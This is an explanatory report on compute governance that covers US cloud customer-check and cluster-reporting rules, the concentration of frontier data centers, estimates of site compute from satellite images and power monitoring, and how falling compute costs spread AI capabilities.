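# Frontier AI Concentration, Trailing Capability and the Visibility of Computing Power

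## What do cloud customer checks and cluster reports assume?

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the computing power, or "compute", on which it runs. The largest AI projects now need so much compute that their machines fill industrial sites, and governments have written or proposed rules that rely on this scale. One central kind, the know-your-customer rule, requires cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, to verify who their customers are and, in some versions, to tell the government about certain uses. The other, cluster reporting, requires anyone who holds a large group of linked AI chips to tell the government about it. Both serve compute visibility, which is how far an outside body can know who holds large amounts of compute and what they use it for.

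The spread of AI ability also complicates this. The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time. Some months or years later, other people can reproduce or run much of what those models could do, often on far smaller machines. An ability that has spread this way is called a trailing capability. Monitoring large computers under these rules will therefore catch only some dangerous work. How much it catches depends on technical facts that have changed considerably since US officials drafted the first of the rules.

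### Training, inference and the arithmetic of compute

A current AI model is a neural network, which in practice is a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, chips run vast amounts of text, images or other data through the network and gradually adjust the weights to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

Training an AI model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of chips, while running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen. Most AI compute overall goes to running models (inference), because companies with millions of users run a great many copies. But someone who wants a model for a private purpose needs only one copy.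 Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are awkward for a regulator who monitors large computers, because their users don't have to repeat the developer's training and need only enough compute for inference.

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation (the letters stand for "floating-point operation"). The total number of FLOP used in training measures the size of a training run. Speed is a separate quantity, FLOP per second, and people often mix the two up because they write both as "FLOPS". The total follows from the hardware:

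training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

The H100, a data-center chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. Chips don't hold their peak over a long run, since they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another; 40% is a reasonable figure for a well-run project. Take 20,000 H100s running for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

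20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Fewer chips can reach the same training total by running for longer. A quarter as many would take about a year, so a large total does not by itself imply an enormous cluster. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. For example, a chip with twice the H100's peak speed counts as two H100s.

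### Why governments chose to watch chips

AI development has other inputs: data, algorithms and skilled people. The case for watching compute starts from how much it matters. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models doubled roughly every six months, a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years, and that performance has improved fairly smoothly with compute along curves known as scaling laws. (Those laws predict how well a model does at its training objective, typically guessing the next word. They are less reliable about when a particular skill will appear, which is what a security official would most like to know.)

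Two of the four properties that make compute suitable for regulation are that it is detectable and excludable. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which Amazon's cloud business had announced, would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. A facility that size needs permits and a power allocation and can cost several billion dollars. OpenAI's Stargate project has since moved to sites measured in gigawatts. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and capacity that one person is using is unavailable to anyone else. By contrast, a published algorithm or a leaked model costs almost nothing to copy, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

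Compute, unlike talent, is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications. Its supply is also concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has limits. An owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, though nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer when they wrote. Finding the building also doesn't reveal which model is inside, or whether the machines are doing AI work at all. Sastry and colleagues also list specialized low-compute models with dangerous abilities as a limit, and they recommend that governments leave small-scale computing alone. That recommendation is sensible on privacy grounds, but it means that compute governance, by design,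 does little against a danger that fits on a few dozen chips.

### The 2024 cloud proposal

The first US plan to identify cloud customers was aimed at hackers, not AI training. Foreign attackers rented American servers, launched attacks from them and moved to new servers, sometimes through foreign resellers who might keep no record of their clients. Executive Order 13984 of January 19, 2021 told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks. Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, President Biden's main order on AI, added a duty to report foreign training runs. On January 29, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, combined the two in one proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

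Under the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, as recorded in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, a US provider would have had to collect a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verify the customer's identity before opening the account. The provider would have had to do the same for anyone who owned a quarter or more of the customer, and the checks would have covered free trials. Providers would have had to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last active. Accounts that belonged wholly to US persons would have been exempt.

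These checks did not depend on the size of the account, so in principle they could have covered a foreign hacker renting one chip. They would have given the customer's name but no description of the work. Some commenters on an earlier notice told the Bureau of Industry and Security that malicious actors are savvy enough to avoid even identity verification.

The training reports were narrower and more informative than the identity checks. A provider had to report when it knew of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities "that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". The report would give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the finished weights. In one of the rule's examples, a US company invests in a foreign firm by giving it cloud credits.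 The investment is reportable if the company has reason to believe the firm will use the credits to train such a model. Providers with a good enough program against abuse could get an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the training reports.

The proposal set no numerical threshold. It described worrying abilities, including finding software vulnerabilities and automating deceptive messages, and left the technical conditions to interpretive rules that the department would publish later. Until the department decided, under Executive Order 14110 the duty would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster above the order's own reporting threshold.

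### Executive Order 14110 and its thresholds

Another part of the same order directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Developers of the largest models had to report on their training runs, security and safety tests. The table lists the order's thresholds and the number of H100s needed to reach them. The calculations use the same 40% assumption as above for training runs and the power figure from Sastry and colleagues for an eight-chip server.

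| What triggered a report | Threshold in the order | Roughly what it takes | Power for the chip servers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a general model | more than 10²⁶ operations | 20,000 H100s for 145 days | 25 megawatts |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequence data | more than 10²³ operations | 100 H100s for 29 days | 0.13 megawatts |
| Holding a cluster in one data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | 10²⁰ operations per second at theoretical peak | 100,000 H100s | 130 megawatts |

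(The cluster figure is loose. The order did not fix a number format, and an H100 working with 8-bit numbers is about twice as fast, which would halve the count.)

The 20,000-chip cluster in the first row is a fifth of the reportable size, yet it could train a reportable model in under five months. The government would have learned of that run only from the developer's own report. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one because the drafters worried that a much smaller specialized model could be dangerous. A hundred chips draw about as much power as a hundred American homes, which no satellite would detect, so the biological threshold already relied on developers' own reports. Later laws also used total training compute, with thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's law.

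### What became of the two instruments

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) confirms the revocation, which ended the order's cluster reporting and its mandate for reports on foreign training runs. The same notice lists Executive Order 13984, the basis for the identity checks, and does not indicate that it has been revoked.

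The cloud proposal had not become binding law by July 16, 2026. It would have added a "Subpart D" on cloud providers to part 7 of the Commerce Department's regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Redesignation of Regulations for Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services* (2024) moved that part to a new number, 791, in July 2024. A final rule in effect would have appeared in part 791 of eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition of the regulations, but on July 16, 2026, that part had a Subpart D about connected vehicles and nothing about cloud customers. The remote-access rule of November 2026, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is an export control on chips in another part of the regulations.

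Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says the 2023 order showed that reporting by cloud providers is feasible, while granting that nobody has tested its accuracy against people trying to evade it. That seems too generous, because the order told a department to write a cloud rule and the department got only as far as a draft. A draft can show that officials know what to ask for, but it is little evidence of whether providers could supply it.

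### Three claims that need testing

The reasoning behind training reports and cluster reports combines three claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

1. Dangerous capability needs large compute.
2. Outside bodies can see large compute.
3. Seeing it leaves time to act.

The claim that dangerous capability needs large compute does not distinguish between building a capability and using it. The claim is most plausible for the first developer to reach a capability, since frontier models have taken the largest training runs. It is much weaker for someone who downloads the resulting model, and it may be false for a specialized model that never needed much compute. Evidence against the claim would be a model with a seriously harmful ability that people can train, or simply run, on hardware well below the thresholds in the table. The answer could easily differ between, say, breaking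 into computer networks and designing a pathogen, so a single verdict for "dangerous AI" would not be very useful.

The buildings and power lines of large computing sites are hard to hide, but the work done inside is harder for outsiders to see. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on figures that companies report about themselves, and have no independent technical means of checking them. Automated classifiers have told AI training apart from other computing with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their workloads. A customer can also split a job between several providers.

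The 2024 proposal gives numbers only for the claim about time. A provider would have had 15 days to report after a covered transaction, or after learning of one, and a report through a foreign reseller could have taken 30 days to reach the government. A cluster of 100,000 H100s passes 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days, so it could reach that total before the reseller's report arrived. In many cases the warning would have come sooner, because signing the agreement to train already counted as a transaction. However, the training-report section would have let the government only ask further questions, not halt a run. To shut out a foreign customer, the government would have had to use separate "special measures", which were reserved for malicious cyber activity and which providers would not have had to carry out until 180 days after the official finding.

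Once a developer publishes a model's weights, control over chips no longer gives control over the model. The time left to prepare is the lag between a frontier model reaching some level of ability and a downloadable model matching it. A report on a frontier training run is then mostly advance notice of what many other people will be able to do after that lag, and it helps only if somebody uses the time to fix the systems those people could attack.

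## How concentrated is frontier computing, and how much of it can be seen?

Only a few companies can pay for frontier compute. The hyperscalers, the firms that build data centers on the largest scale, spent $156.1 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of a research group that tracks the growth of AI. They had spent $140.6 billion in the quarter before. If the trend holds, the total will be about $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027. (Capital spending covers more than AI, so not all of this money goes into AI chips and the buildings around them.)

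Spending on this scale strains even these firms. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an index of the group's research, includes a June projection that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would together spend more on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations bring in. Outside money has been available so far, and an August study of Anthropic's building plans in the same index concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

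The table lists the five largest sites that Epoch AI knows of, ranked by compute. Information about their users comes from a listing Epoch AI published in June 2026. IT power is the power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads.

| Site | Owner | Users | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
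| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

OpenAI or Anthropic uses four of these five sites, but neither owns any of them. At Abilene, which OpenAI uses, Oracle holds the chips, so the revoked 2023 order would have required Oracle to report the site's location and computing power. The 2024 cloud proposal exempted American customers, so it would not have required Oracle to identify OpenAI. The government would have learned what OpenAI was doing there mainly from OpenAI's own training reports.

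A ranking of single sites also understates Google's compute, which is spread more widely. In June, Epoch AI listed 17 sites for Google DeepMind, some of them unfinished. The largest site running at the time had about 310,000 H100-equivalents.

The developers who could train a frontier model are harder to count, because companies rarely disclose how much of a site one training run uses. The users of the biggest clusters are a reasonable proxy: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). (Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also uses part of Colossus 2.) There are probably around six, though this count could miss a developer that gets unusually good results from less compute.

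The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. These rates imply that the largest sites get about 40% more compute from each watt every year. An observer who measures only power and doesn't update their assumptions about chips will increasingly underestimate the compute at new sites.

### Stargate

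Stargate is a $500 billion project of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey from April, puts the planned capacity of its seven American sites at over 9 gigawatts by 2029. That would power about 20 million H100-equivalents, as much AI compute as the world had at the end of 2025. Only the Abilene site was running in April. The power figures below are for whole facilities, so they are larger than IT power.

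| Site | Planned power | State in April 2026 | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | partly running | third quarter of 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | roofing the first building | late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | foundation work | late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | frame and roof of the first building | late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | foundation work | late 2028 |
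| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | foundation work | late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | some cleared land | unknown |

The completion dates are uncertain. Vantage, the developer of the Shackelford County site, said it would hand over the first building in late 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* relies on a state filing that puts the end of construction in February 2027. Epoch AI then allows six months for installing and testing the equipment, so it estimates that the first 140 megawatts of IT power will be available in August 2027.

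Tenants can also change. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then joined Crusoe, the company that built the site, on the adjacent 900-megawatt plot. The construction looks the same from above whoever the tenant is, so outsiders learned of the switch from news and company statements.

### Estimating a site's compute from outside

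Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group estimates numbers of chips from photographs. The analysts use news reports, company announcements, social media and older databases to find a rough location. They then search satellite images for cooling equipment around the buildings or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A warehouse may have one of these features but is unlikely to have them all. Free images are good enough to follow land clearing and construction, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires a resolution of about 30 centimeters per pixel, and the analysts usually have to buy those images.

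Permits add details that images don't show. Data centers normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute the air. The permit application gives the number and capacity of the generators, and often includes blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Some companies also voluntarily disclose power or chip counts.

The next step is to estimate power from the cooling. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the cooling equipment has to match the machines inside. The group fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. Then:

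IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The power of the whole facility is IT power multiplied by a further factor, which is 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for others unless there is better evidence.

A Google building in Omaha is a good check on the model. The model predicts 210.5 megawatts of cooling from the building's seven cooling towers, which have two 5.5-meter fans each. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

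To get from power to chips, the analysts need to know which chips the building holds. If nobody has disclosed this, they infer it from the owner's known purchases, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. The calculation is then:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak speed of one chip ÷ peak speed of an H100

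The speeds are for 8-bit numbers, because the group believes most frontier training runs now use them. It estimates cost much more crudely, at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking.

The group calculates that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. The cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the available reference values, but the group had adjusted the model using those same values, so the test is weaker than it looks. Unusual designs cause bigger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

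### Abilene in numbers

Abilene is an easier case than most because Crusoe disclosed that each building holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and has 103 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's analysts also had six sources for one building's facility power, with figures from 139 to 190 megawatts, and they settled on 147. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so each building has roughly 127,000 H100-equivalents. For eight buildings, the November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives totals of 1.02 million H100-equivalents, 824 megawatts of IT power and $31.2 billion.

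The dates are less certain than the sizes. In April, Epoch AI estimated that four of the eight buildings were already running. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were in operation, which is consistent with only two buildings. Epoch AI now gives 255,000 H100-equivalents and 206 megawatts for March, and 509,000 H100-equivalents and 412 megawatts from late May. So the April estimate was about twice the real figure, and the correction came from a company statement.

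For the last two buildings, the November date rests on an analogy. In March, Building 8 looked about as far along as Building 3 had in September 2025, and the analysts allowed it the same seven months to start up. (Elsewhere in the entry, Building 3 started in late May, which makes it eight months and would move the full million to late November.)

The totals allow two simple ratios:

824 million watts ÷ 1,019,000 ≈ 809 watts per H100-equivalent

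$31.2 billion ÷ 1,019,000 ≈ $30,600 per H100-equivalent

The dollar figure is the power multiplied by $38 per watt, so it isn't independent evidence about cost. The watts per H100-equivalent are more informative because they vary so much with the chips. New Carlisle needs about 1,270 watts per H100-equivalent. The Shackelford County site should need about 390, because it will use newer chips than Abilene's. Two buildings with identical cooling could therefore differ threefold in compute, and nobody can see the chips from above.

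The formula for training FLOP gives a sense of what Abilene could do. Suppose the whole site works on one training run for 90 days and achieves 40% of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers, which is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each H100-equivalent:

1,019,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

With 8-bit numbers the total would be about 6 × 10²⁷. Even the lower figure is about 30 times the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2023 order, and the site would pass it in about three days. A 10²⁶ FLOP run lasting 90 days would need only about 3% of the site, or 26 megawatts. Satellite images can therefore show that a site is capable of reportable runs, but not how many take place there.

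### What an image leaves out

Satellite images are a good check on builders who exaggerate. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, followed a data center that Khazna was building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

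Photographs can also reveal broken rules. Aerial photographs of xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines by April 2025, although the available permits covered only 15. The company began dismantling the extra turbines after public complaints.

FAS concludes that images are better for tracking construction than for tracking activity afterwards. A finished data center changes very little on the outside, and parked cars indicate only that staff are probably there. Thermal images might help. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite that can map heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, which may be enough to show whether a data center is running, but not what it is computing.

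The outside of a data center also doesn't show who is using it. xAI built the first Colossus site, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as its user. The same listing names no user for a site in Malaysia with about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Developers often keep their rental deals secret, so even a perfect estimate of a site's size may not reveal who uses it or how much of it they use.

Many sites are also missing from the public record. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By December 3, 2026, the database had grown to 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily secret, because Epoch AI prioritizes large sites, most of them American. It acknowledges that the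 many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

The same method works outside the United States, but with more guesswork. Local governments differ in which permits they publish, and substations in China are often indoors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* judged which buildings at Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia were running, based partly on the colored streaks that spinning fans leave in the images. It also used a local government announcement and a reported figure for how many of the area's server racks were in use.

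They estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, which is 14% of Colossus 2's power but only 5 to 7% of its compute, depending on which of the group's November figures one uses. Huawei's chips need about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, so applying Abilene's power-to-compute ratio to the site would overestimate its compute by a factor of 2.6.

American developers also use compute abroad. At a Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, the Emirati company G42 owns the chips and OpenAI will use them. Epoch AI projected in June that the site would have 250,000 H100-equivalents by December 2026 and 2 million by early 2028.

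Developers can also spread one training run over many sites, so the size of any one site is a less reliable guide to the size of the run. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) still expect the largest firms to lead.

### Recognizing training from electricity

Power monitoring might identify a workload even if images can't. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that power monitoring alone could not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study had measured its false-alarm rate. Between September and November, four papers supplied some of the missing measurements, at scales from one chip to the national grid.

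In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip trained or ran 17 open-weight language models, or did one of 25 other things, including sitting idle. A classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work, and was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data.

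The method works mainly because training updates the model's weights and inference does not. The speed of the update depends mostly on how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory, so the chip draws less power during this step, leaving a recognizable dip in the power trace. Gargiulo and Kulp tried disguising training as inference. A classifier trained on other disguises still detected most of the disguised training, and the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

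A classifier of this kind needs examples of what it should catch. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method in which the inspector records only the work that the operator has declared and flags anything that looks different. Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of supply-current recordings from one H200 and fitted a model to those of idle time and inference. The model flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows containing undeclared training. When Kimpson ran it continuously, it detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

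The result depends on a sound reference recording. If the recording leaves out some of the declared work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which the inspector will notice. Other faults in the recording can make the monitor miss training with no sign that anything is wrong. The inspector can catch some of these faults by running known training and checking that the alarm goes off.

I expect access to be a bigger problem for these two methods than accuracy. Both need a probe on the chip's own power supply, and Abilene has about 400,000 chips. Inspectors could sample them, but they would still need to get inside the building and keep the operator away from the probes. Both papers also used a single chip, so it is unclear how well a detector would work on other hardware.

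A meter on the power line into the building would be much easier to install. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results. This happens about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The rhythm drifts when a slow or overheated chip holds up the rest. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a technique from sonar to track the drifting rhythm. With a 1% false alarm rate, the technique detected at least 96% of unconcealed training runs from five minutes of data. A meter that takes two readings a second is enough.

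A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a site doing only inference would set off about three false alarms a day at a 1% false-alarm rate. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days by combining the evidence over time.

All of the data-center traces were simulated, though, because facility-scale measurements are proprietary. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real traces. The meter also identifies training by its regular rhythm, and some large batches of inference may have a similar one. The study partly answers Ansari's objection, but a regulator would need the false-alarm rate from real data centers.

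Electricity use can also reveal undeclared sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers a group of 16 H100s, which would draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American households. A training cluster runs around the clock, so its draw is unusually steady, while a typical business averages about half its peak load because it closes at night. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had an average load above 90% of their peak in a typical month. A small cluster on its own meter would therefore stand out to the electricity company, and satellites can readily spot sites above roughly 10 megawatts.

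BC Hydro, a utility in British Columbia, used a similar method to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, comparing readings from feeder lines and customer meters. Parshall estimates that a typical grower used 20 to 40 kilowatts, and the company cut the theft by more than 80%. A steady load is only a reason to inspect, however, since some ordinary businesses also run day and night. The method also can't pick out very small loads. By Parshall's assumptions, a single H100 with its cooling draws about 1.6 kilowatts, barely more than an average household. One H100 is far too little for a frontier training run, but it may be enough to run a smaller downloaded model.

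Power monitoring also can't show how good a model is. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, and they may keep some private. On a power meter, this internal use looks like any other inference, such as answering customers' questions. Kimpson's comparison with declared work might in principle detect a change of model, but the tests used only one small model, with 168 million parameters, so nobody knows whether it would. For now, an outside body would have to learn about an unreleased model from the company or its staff.

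## Why do falling costs help both the largest spenders and everyone else?

A company that keeps its model private can't stop the cost of building an equivalent from falling. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why falling costs spread existing abilities to more people without necessarily eroding the biggest spenders' lead.

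Their model combines two kinds of progress. Hardware price performance is the number of operations that a dollar buys, which for AI chips doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021. Algorithmic efficiency is how good a model a developer gets from a given number of operations. If fₕ converts dollars into operations and fₐ converts operations into performance, then:

performance = fₐ(fₕ(dollars spent on training compute))

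Pilz and colleagues call the combined function compute efficiency. When it rises, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it (the access effect). Every budget, including the largest, also buys more performance (the performance effect).

Suppose a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a constant budget, and any model above a certain level of performance has some ability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches that level first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual has ability X, the large investor has a much better model. This order follows if performance rises with compute and everyone gets the same efficiency gains. Specialized models can be exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took.

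Large investors may also develop a model with a dangerous ability without noticing. Pilz and colleagues warn that, without rigorous testing, some abilities may go undiscovered until after release, when malicious users also have access to the model.

### The two effects in numbers

Suppose compute efficiency triples every year, and a developer has just spent $100 million on a model with a new ability. After t years, the same ability costs $100 million ÷ 3ᵗ. A leader who also triples its spending gets 3 × 3 = 9 times as much effective compute each year. (Effective compute is the amount a developer would have needed at the starting efficiency to get the same result.)

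| Years later | Cost of the original ability | Effective compute on a fixed $100 million | Effective compute if spending triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | $33 million | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | $11 million | 9 | 81 |
| 3 | $3.7 million | 27 | 729 |
| 4 | $1.2 million | 81 | 6,561 |

After four years a small company could afford the original ability, while the leader would be spending $8.1 billion on a model with 6,561 times the effective compute. It is reasonable to assume that the leader's spending triples each year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and cheaper hardware accounts for only about 1.4-fold of that.

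### How long a smaller developer needs to catch up

The same arithmetic gives the lag of a follower with one-thirtieth of the leader's compute. The follower can match the leader's model once efficiency has improved thirtyfold. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, this takes t years, where gᵗ = 30, so:

lag = ln 30 ÷ ln g

When g is 3, the lag is 3.40 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 3.1 years if the follower's compute stays constant and only efficiency improves. If the follower also tripled its compute every year, the lag would be about 1.5 years. If only the leader kept tripling its compute, the follower's lag behind each new frontier model would grow by a year every year.

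A threefold gain is close to the standard estimate for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but it is probably too low for recent models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the current gain at about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. That guess also covers post-training, the later stage that turns the model into an assistant or teaches it to reason. Much of the gain probably comes from better data rather than better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmark scores, gives an estimate of about 6× a year.

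Followers depend on how quickly the compute needed to repeat an old result falls, which can be faster than efficiency gains at the frontier. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, measures this catch-up rate directly by tracking the smallest training run that had reached each of a range of benchmark scores by each date. The results suggest that the compute needed falls by 16× to 60× a year, depending on the averaging method, and the overall forecast for the next year was 20×. The rates for individual scores ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, so the exact figure is unreliable.

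*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates to get a much lower rate, about 2.5× a year. Three of the estimates go back to 2012, and one includes only improvements that work equally well at every scale. The table shows how much the lag depends on which rate is used.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Lag with 1/30 of the compute | Lag with 1/10 of the compute |
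|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Tadepalli's pooled estimate | 3.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 3× | Example above | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 6× | Benchmark index | 1.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.5 years | 1.0 years |
| 20× | MIRI's forecast | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| 50× | Top of Epoch AI's range | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |

A rate of 10× a year seems the most reasonable, because it covers the recent models that followers are trying to match. At that rate, followers would still take a year and a half to close a thirtyfold compute gap, whereas downloadable models have often been less than a year behind the frontier. Closing the gap in six months through efficiency alone would take gains of 30² = 900× a year. So either the gap is smaller than thirtyfold or followers have other ways to catch up, and probably both are true.

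The calculation also overstates how much small developers benefit, because it assumes that everyone gets the same efficiency gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the largest gains depend on scale. An earlier estimate put a decade of algorithmic progress at 22,000-fold, but for a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from hardware. Most of the progress came from the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute. These results extrapolate from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

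*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Three improvements that work at any scale together cut the compute needed for a small model by a factor of 3.5, while the Transformer cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more at large scale. Developers often have to test the most valuable improvements with a lot of compute to recognize them, and small developers don't have that much.

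### Copying, distilling and downloading

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with about a tenth of the frontier's compute try to keep up. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A technique that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged, so it must help the smaller spenders more to narrow the gap.

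Original research probably doesn't give smaller developers an advantage over the richest companies. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has made notable efficiency improvements, but most compute at AI companies goes to experiments, and the richest companies can run the most of them. They can also outbid others for researchers. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are around twice those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

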